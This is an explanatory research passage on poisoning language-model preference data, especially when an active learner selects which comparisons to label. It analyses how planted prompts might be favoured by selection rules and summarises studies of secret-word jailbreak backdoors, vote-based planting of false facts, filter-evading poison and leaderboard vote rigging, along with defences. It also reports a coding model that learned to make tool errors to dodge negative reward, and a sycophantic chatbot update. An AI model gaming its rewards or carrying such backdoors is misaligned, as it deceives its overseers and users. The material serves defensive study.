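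The rule nevertheless helped in their tests, possibly because the contrast between a good and a bad response is useful in itself. After 512 labelled comparisons, the oracle preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the entropy rule and 56% for random choice. Melikidze and colleagues built two selection rules on the idea that this contrast is useful, and both also select for large gaps.

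The advantage may fade as training continues. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested the method of Muldrew and colleagues on Llama-2, an open-weight language model, and found that it did worse than random choice. They suggest that once the reward estimates are accurate, the pairs with the largest gaps are ones the model already ranks correctly.

The third rule applies query by committee to several reward models, called an ensemble, and picks the pair for which their predicted preferences vary most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls this the most common uncertainty-based acquisition function. The rule tends to choose pairs whose average gap is small, since some models must score A higher and others B. But a near tie alone does not get a pair chosen, because the models may all predict that the two responses are equally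 good.

One of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested shows how the gap and the disagreement interact. It takes a high and a low estimate of the probability that A wins and queries the pair for which they are furthest apart. If the ensemble's average gap is g and its uncertainty about that gap is u, the distance is

1 / (1 + e^(−(g + u))) − 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − u))).

When u is 1, this is 0.46 for a tie but 0.10 for a gap of 3. The pair with a gap of 3 would need almost three times as much uncertainty to rank as high as the tie.

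Some recent methods fit none of these descriptions. *ActiveDPO* queries pairs that would change the model in ways that earlier labels have not. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each problem several times and queries the problems on which its final answers agree least. It also queries some problems on which the answers agree but which are unlike any the oracle has recently confirmed. An attacker would therefore need to know which kind of rule the developer uses, since a prompt that produces near ties could rank first under one rule and last under another.

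### Who writes the prompt and who writes the responses

An attacker who plants an image controls every pixel, but a candidate for preference labelling consists of a prompt and two responses, which often come from different sources.

| Method | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Pairs available for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Public film reviews and Reddit posts | Latest version of the model in training | One per round |
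| *ActiveDPO* | Reddit posts and a question-answering dataset | Latest version of the model in training | Three per round |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Prompt datasets | 30 open-weight language models | Many, but the learner always queries exactly one |
| Xu and colleagues | Public maths and physics problems, plus new ones written by the model | Current version of the model in training | One per round |

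Someone who posts on a public forum or uses a chatbot might get a prompt into such a pool, but the developer's software generates the responses. The attacker has to influence the score through responses they did not write and may never see, which gives them much less control than supplying a whole image would.

Some outsiders could control more. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) assumes an attacker who can add complete preference pairs to the reward model's training data. If a developer selects from a public dataset of prompts and responses, the dataset's publisher would control everything except the new labels. An attacker could also publish a language model and hope that developers add it to a collection like the one Melikidze and colleagues used, where it would write one of the 30 responses to every prompt.

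The method also limits how much a planted prompt can gain. In the Reddit experiment, the learner queried 128 of the 2,048 pairs in each round, so enrichment could not exceed 16. If 0.5% of the prompts were planted, about ten would be among the 2,048, and if all ten were queried, they would make up 8% of the new labels. The method in *ActiveUltraFeedback* queries one pair for every prompt, so prompt-level enrichment is always 1. An attacker could still affect which responses the oracle compares, but planted prompts would not make up a larger share of the labels than of the prompts.

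### An example with three pairs

Suppose a pool holds three prompts, and the language model has written responses A and B to each. Three reward models score all six responses. The table uses invented numbers, and its second-to-last row gives the standard deviation of the three predicted probabilities.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1: scores of A and B | 1.2 and 1.0 | 2.4 and −0.6 | 1.8 and −0.2 |
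| Reward model 2: scores of A and B | 1.0 and 0.9 | 2.0 and −0.8 | 0.1 and 1.8 |
| Reward model 3: scores of A and B | 1.3 and 1.0 | 2.2 and −1.0 | 1.0 and 0.7 |
| Average lead of A | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Probability that A wins, by model | 55%, 52%, 57% | 95%, 94%, 96% | 88%, 15%, 57% |
| Entropy of answers to the prompt | 90 nats | 40 nats | 55 nats |
| Disagreement, in percentage points | 2 | 1 | 30 |
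| Queried first by | Entropy | Largest gap | Ensemble disagreement |

Pairs 1 and 3 have the same average lead. In pair 1 every reward model scores the two responses about equally, while in pair 3 two of the models give much higher scores to opposite responses.

An attacker now adds a fourth prompt and wants the learner to query it first. If the learner uses entropy, the model's answers to that prompt must average more than 90 nats. This is probably the easiest target, because the attacker can estimate the entropy on a similar public model and try prompts that lead to longer or more varied answers. A developer could remove part of this advantage by dividing the entropy by answer length. *ActiveDPO* makes a comparable correction, because its score would otherwise favour short texts.

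If the learner selects pairs by the largest gap, the two responses' average scores must differ by more than 3.0. Suppose the planted prompt leads the language model to write either a good response with a score of 2.2 or a bad one with a score of −1.0. A pair with one of each has a gap of 3.2 and goes to the front of the queue. If both kinds are equally likely, the chance of getting such a pair is 50% with two responses and 75% if the learner writes three and considers every pair. If only one response in ten is bad, the chance is 18% with two responses and 27% with three. Even when such a pair is selected, an honest label on it helps the learner unless the prompt also contains a working trigger.

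The planted pair needs a spread of more than 30 points to win under ensemble disagreement. Predicted probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% would give 33 points. At those probabilities, A leads by 2.2 in one reward model, ties in another and trails by 2.2 in the third. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) shows that a method can generate responses about which two reward models are very uncertain together. But that method writes the response, which an outsider who controls only the prompt cannot do. It also stopped working after two rounds of retraining the reward model on such responses.

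### Why the image results may not carry over

Double-Cross and ALA tuned a fixed image until the model was unsure about it. A prompt has no fixed score under the gap or disagreement rules, because the developer samples new responses to it. Muldrew and colleagues deliberately allowed some variety when sampling, so the same prompt could rank near the top in one round and near the bottom in the next. Averaging over many responses, as the entropy rule does with eight, would make a prompt's score steadier.

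The model also changes between rounds. Tuned images in ALA lost their advantage after one round of retraining, and the same could happen to prompts. Retraining changes both the responses to a planted prompt and the scores those responses receive. Preparing prompts on a stand-in model may not help much either. In *ActiveDPO*, the preference dataset that worked best for one version of a small language model worked worst for another version. That experiment measured which data were useful, not which data the learner queried, but it suggests that the best comparisons to collect depend on the model.

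A successful attack probably needs many similar prompts that share a trigger, and selection rules that favour variety make this difficult. In *ActiveDPO*, a pair's score falls as the learner labels other pairs that affect the model in the same way. In a simplified case where every planted pair has the same effect, labelling n of them reduces the score of the rest to 1/√(1 + n) of its starting value, or 71% after one label, 50% after three and 30% after ten. Pairs with other effects would soon outscore the remaining planted pairs. Removing near-duplicate prompts before selection would also reduce the number of planted prompts.

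Some such rules would not protect the learner. The part of *CoAct* that selects unfamiliar problems measures how far each problem is from those on which the oracle has confirmed the model's preferred answer. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a cluster of planted problems, the oracle never confirms that answer, so the cluster still counts as unfamiliar. The learner could keep querying the cluster until training corrected the answer, though by then the labels would have made the model better at those problems.

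Triggers are harder to hide in text than in images. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but a word is either in a prompt or not. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists words, sentences and writing styles among the triggers for text, all of which a person can read. A developer can also search for them, for example by checking which phrases are much more common in the queried prompts than in the whole pool.

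Still, a visible trigger need not look suspicious. Real users write odd phrases and make mistakes, and annotators judge the responses, not the prompt, so a distinctive writing style could serve as a trigger, as glasses do in a photograph. Harmful content would not give the attacker away either. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers expect harmful prompts in preference data because they want to teach the model how to respond to them.

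### The nearest experiments

Most published attacks on preference data skip the selection step. The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* puts pairs straight into the training set. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who reverses labels in a fixed dataset and cannot create new pairs. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a user both writes the prompts and votes on the responses.

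The closest experiment to the image attacks concerns a different kind of selection, the quality scoring that many developers use to keep only the best training texts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, designed texts that pass this filter and still make a language model more likely to follow harmful instructions.

The method uses a second language model to rewrite a sample many times. It first looks for versions that would push the victim's parameters in nearly the same direction as openly harmful examples, then for versions that keep this effect while scoring well on quality. When the filter discarded 90% of the data, it kept more than 90% of the planted samples that had started out as harmful text. That is an enrichment of about 9 or more, out of a possible 10. The resulting models' responses averaged between 3.30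 and 4.01 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

This shows that an attacker can tune text to get a high selection score without losing its harmful effect. It does not show that the same is possible with preference queries, because the attacker wrote both the instruction and the response, and no oracle chose between alternatives. The score was also easier to predict. Li and colleagues found that their samples kept their advantage under other quality filters, whereas ALA's images lost theirs on other networks, probably because different filters give high scores to similar writing.

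A direct test could use a learner like the one in the Reddit experiment. Researchers would plant equal numbers of tuned and untuned prompts in its pool and count how many of each the learner queried. They would then have the oracle label the pairs honestly and check whether the trained model behaved differently when the trigger was present. Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues have both published code for selecting comparisons, so researchers would not have to build the learner from scratch.

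## Experiments in which outsiders write the prompt and cast the vote

In the experiments closest to planting preference prompts, the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. An experiment from 2023 simulates a dishonest paid annotator, and one from 2025 simulates a chatbot user who gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Neither uses an acquisition function to select among the attacker's contributions, so the model trains on all of them. The results suggest roughly how much poisoned preference data an attacker needs in the training set, but not how hard it is to get that data into the set when an active learner chooses what to include.

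### A dishonest annotator

Rando and Tramèr, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, based their attacker on how Anthropic collected a public dataset. A single annotator wrote each prompt, read two responses from a language model and picked the less harmful one. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each and picks the more harmful response. If the attack works, the trained model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the word is present.

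To simulate the attack, the researchers took about 42,500 comparisons from the dataset. In a random share of them, they added the word to the prompt and reversed the annotator's choice. They then trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the altered data.

The swapped choices are false labels, which Double-Cross does not need. If an honest annotator received the attacker's prompts, they would pick the harmless response, and the model would learn to refuse whether or not the prompt contained the secret word. Rando and Tramèr note that a developer could make data collection more robust by having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses.

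The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the harmless response the higher score.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

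With only 212 poisoned comparisons, the reward model scored the harmful response higher more than half the time when the trigger word was present. An operator who tested it on ordinary prompts would have seen no loss of accuracy. The larger reward model gave similar results, and other trigger words worked about as well.

### Why the language model needed ten times as much

The backdoor appeared in the finished language model only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the share that had broken the reward model. In the second stage of training, the reward model scores the responses, so the attacker can no longer choose a winner. The language model has to write a harmful response before that response can earn a high reward, and a model that mostly refuses will seldom write one. More poisoned comparisons strengthen the reward model's wrong preference and put the secret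 word into more of the second-stage prompts, which gives the language model more chances to produce the rewarded behaviour.

This explanation depends on the developer using the same prompts in both stages, as Rando and Tramèr assumed. If the second stage used new prompts, the secret word might never appear in them. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checks the annotators' work.

Poisoning 3% of the prompts was enough if the second stage ran for two passes over the data, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number used in training. Two passes at 3% include about 2,550 poisoned prompts, more than the 2,130 in one pass at 5%. But the 2,550 are the same 1,280 prompts shown twice, and the model may learn less from repeats than from new examples. An attacker who poisoned only requests about murder also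 succeeded with 3%, but that backdoor did not extend well to other harmful topics.

### A chatbot user who votes

A chatbot user can vote on responses but can't directly control what they contain. Hilel and colleagues showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that the user can influence the content indirectly through the prompt. The user gives the model a true statement and a false one, asks it to pick one at random, and votes for the response when it picks the false one. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the false statement when people ask ordinary questions about the subject.

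The random choice matters because, as with images, a model learns little from an example it is already certain about. Let p be the probability that the model picks the false statement. In a simplified model with only two possible responses, the push from an upvote is proportional to 1 − p, and the user gets the chance to cast it with probability p. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

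p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. An even split is best for the attacker.

An upvote for the false sentence is hard to call a false label. The user asked for one of two sentences and got one, so the upvote is a fair judgement of how well the model followed the instruction. The bias comes from withholding the upvote when the model picks the true sentence. In the experiment on computer code, the attacker downvotes the true sentence, which is harder to defend.

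### Models, votes and effects

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters, using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO learns from votes on single responses and doesn't need paired responses. The ordinary votes came from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr's developers had already used to train the model, so these votes should have changed it little. The researchers used a script to assemble the training sets and assign the votes, without a live service or an acquisition function.

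| False content | Poisoned votes | Total votes | Result without poisoned votes | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, attacker supplies the response | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 97% |
| Invented animal, random choice | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, random choice plus an ordinary question | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| Financial news | 1,000 | 3,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Financial news | 1,000 | 11,000 | 32% | 73% |
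| Insecure computer code | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The top row is a control that estimates the best an attacker could do with direct access to the training data. Attackers without that access did 32 to 46 percentage points worse. Adding an ordinary question, such as what the animal is, recovered some of the loss, presumably because it made the attacker's prompt more like other users' prompts.

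Another control varied the number of ordinary votes in the news experiment, with 240 training runs for each combination. Increasing the ordinary votes from 2,000 to 10,000 reduced the poisoned share from 33% to 9%, but the result fell only from 85% to 73%. This fits poorly with the view that the poisoned share determines the result, although the ordinary votes may do little to counteract the poisoned ones because they cover unrelated subjects and come from a dataset the model had already been trained on.

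The model's general ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge in many subjects, it scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the direct attack, and about 60% in the other experiments.

The percentages in the animal and news experiments are the share of questions on which the model gave the false statement a higher probability than a true one. A model with no preference would score about 50%, so a result of 51% means that 200 votes moved the model from rejecting the claim to having no preference. It doesn't mean that half the people who asked about the animal would get the false answer. A revised version of *LLM Hypnosis* found that the effects also occur with DPO. It also added a test in which the model answers freely and another language model checks the answers for the false claim. For that test, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value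 and trained for three passes to keep the model from collapsing. The settings used for the multiple-choice results may therefore have produced models that could not write usable answers.

The paper describes a few hundred votes as enough, but the code experiment used 2,000. The original experiments covered only two invented animals, four news stories and one coding flaw. A single user could cast 200 votes on a real service, but those votes would make up 10% of the training data only if the service used very few other votes.

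### Later attacks without a vote

The closest later work to a learner that chooses is *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), about a service that keeps updating its model during a conversation. The service trains on a user's message only if the message surprises the model enough. It measures surprise, s, as the average of −ln p over the message's tokens and compares it with a threshold τ. It then gives the update a weight of

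λe^(s − τ),

where λ is a constant. A message 1 nat above the threshold counts for about 2.7 times as much as one that barely passes. This is active selection much like the stream version of active learning, and the user controls the whole item. But the model learns to predict the message itself, so nobody labels anything, and each session starts from the unaltered model.

Other follow-up papers study attacks that don't rely on query selection. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), the attackers write both sides of the conversations they contribute, which the developer has already accepted into the training data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) plants a backdoor in training where software, rather than people, checks the answers. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies a defence that rewrites each newly caught attack on a chatbot into about three training examples.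 An outsider's 18 submissions can therefore become 1% of the data without a selection rule favouring them.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how much preference data an attacker must add to make RLHF or DPO produce a particular behaviour. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a proof from 2025 shows that such an attacker may need a large poisoned set. The 2026 paper itself is about a form of DPO that withstands reversed labels. Reversing labels is closer to the dishonest annotator's attack than to the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the attacker adds new prompts and may not reverse any labels.

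### How developers screen votes

Developers train on users' votes but have published little about how they screen them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI describes several checks on a finished model, including automated tests, trials by experts and a release to a small number of users, but no step that removes malicious votes before training. Checks on general behaviour would probably miss a few false facts, because the poisoned models in *LLM Hypnosis* kept their general ability.

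Cursor, which makes software for programmers, turns users' reactions into rewards for its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version every five hours after testing it. It mentions no screening for malicious users either, but it describes a data filter that went wrong. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the errors as negative examples. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows how a rule for discarding data can distort what a model learns.

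Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which describes an earlier chatbot, compared judging each message separately with judging each user over many messages, and gave less weight to feedback that looked malicious. Judging users worked better because a malicious user tends to offend repeatedly. Like limits on contributors to a pool, judging users helps less against an attacker with many accounts.

The developer could also ask several people to rate each response. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) used the pattern of agreement among raters to infer the correct labels. This worked well even when most raters were malicious, provided they were consistent. Multiple ratings may not work against the random-choice prompt if the developer rechecks only the responses that users upvoted, because honest raters might approve them too. Rechecking a sample of all responses, including those nobody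 voted on, should also add approvals of the true statement and reduce the bias.

Fake voters are hard to keep out of public voting sites. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt and vote between responses from two anonymous models, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), researchers used a program to get past both of the site's bot checks. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), filtering out unlikely votes reduced the effect of rigging, but an attacker could still raise a model by more than six places. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposed logins, rate limits and better detection of malicious users, after discussions with the site's team.

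Outsiders can rarely check what a developer does with preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book, notes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### If a rule chose which votes to use

Suppose a developer collects many votes but trains on only some of them, chosen by a rule. The collected votes then act as the pool. If an attack needs a share t of the training data, the attacker needs a share

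s = t / enrichment

of the collected votes. The table applies this to the shares that worked in the two experiments. It is a calculation, since neither experiment measured enrichment, and it assumes that the same shares would be enough after selection.

| Attack and share of training data | Enrichment 0.2 | Enrichment 1 | Enrichment 5 | Enrichment 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word in the reward model, 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
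| Secret word in the language model, 5% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Invented animal, 10% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.6% |

If the developer used one vote in 16, an attacker could get an enrichment of at most 16. The developer would have to collect 680,000 comparisons to end up with 42,500. To get the secret word into the language model, the attacker would need about 2,100 poisoned comparisons at an enrichment of 16, 34,000 if the rule were neutral, and 170,000 at an enrichment of 0.2.

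The attacker's burden would grow more slowly if attacks depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that this holds for other stages of training, and the news experiment offers some support for it. A developer could then collect and use ten times as many votes without the attacker needing to add ten times as many. Enrichment would still reduce the number of submissions by the same factor as in the table.

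The direction of the effect depends on the selection rule. A rule that favours prompts with unpredictable answers would probably disfavour the random-choice prompt from *LLM Hypnosis*. If the model copies one of two sentences with equal probability, the entropy of its answer is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while an ordinary 100-token answer might have 50 nats. Dividing the entropy by the answer's length would not help the attacker much, because the model is almost certain of each word once it has chosen a sentence.

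A rule that favours large gaps in reward could help the dishonest annotator, whose prompts are meant to draw one harmful response and one harmless one. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning only the comparisons with the largest gaps, as measured by a clean reward model. With 3% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy when the secret word was present fell to 29%, compared with 38% when the poisoned comparisons were chosen at random. With 0.5% poisoned, accuracy was lower with random selection (42.5%) than with the largest gaps (49%). They judged the two approaches about equally effective, so a large-gap rule would help this attacker mainly by selecting more of the poisoned comparisons.

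All of this applies only if the attacker's vote stays with the prompt. If the developer used the rule to choose prompts and then sent them to other annotators, as is normal in active learning, the attacker's prompts would receive only honest labels, even at an enrichment of 16.
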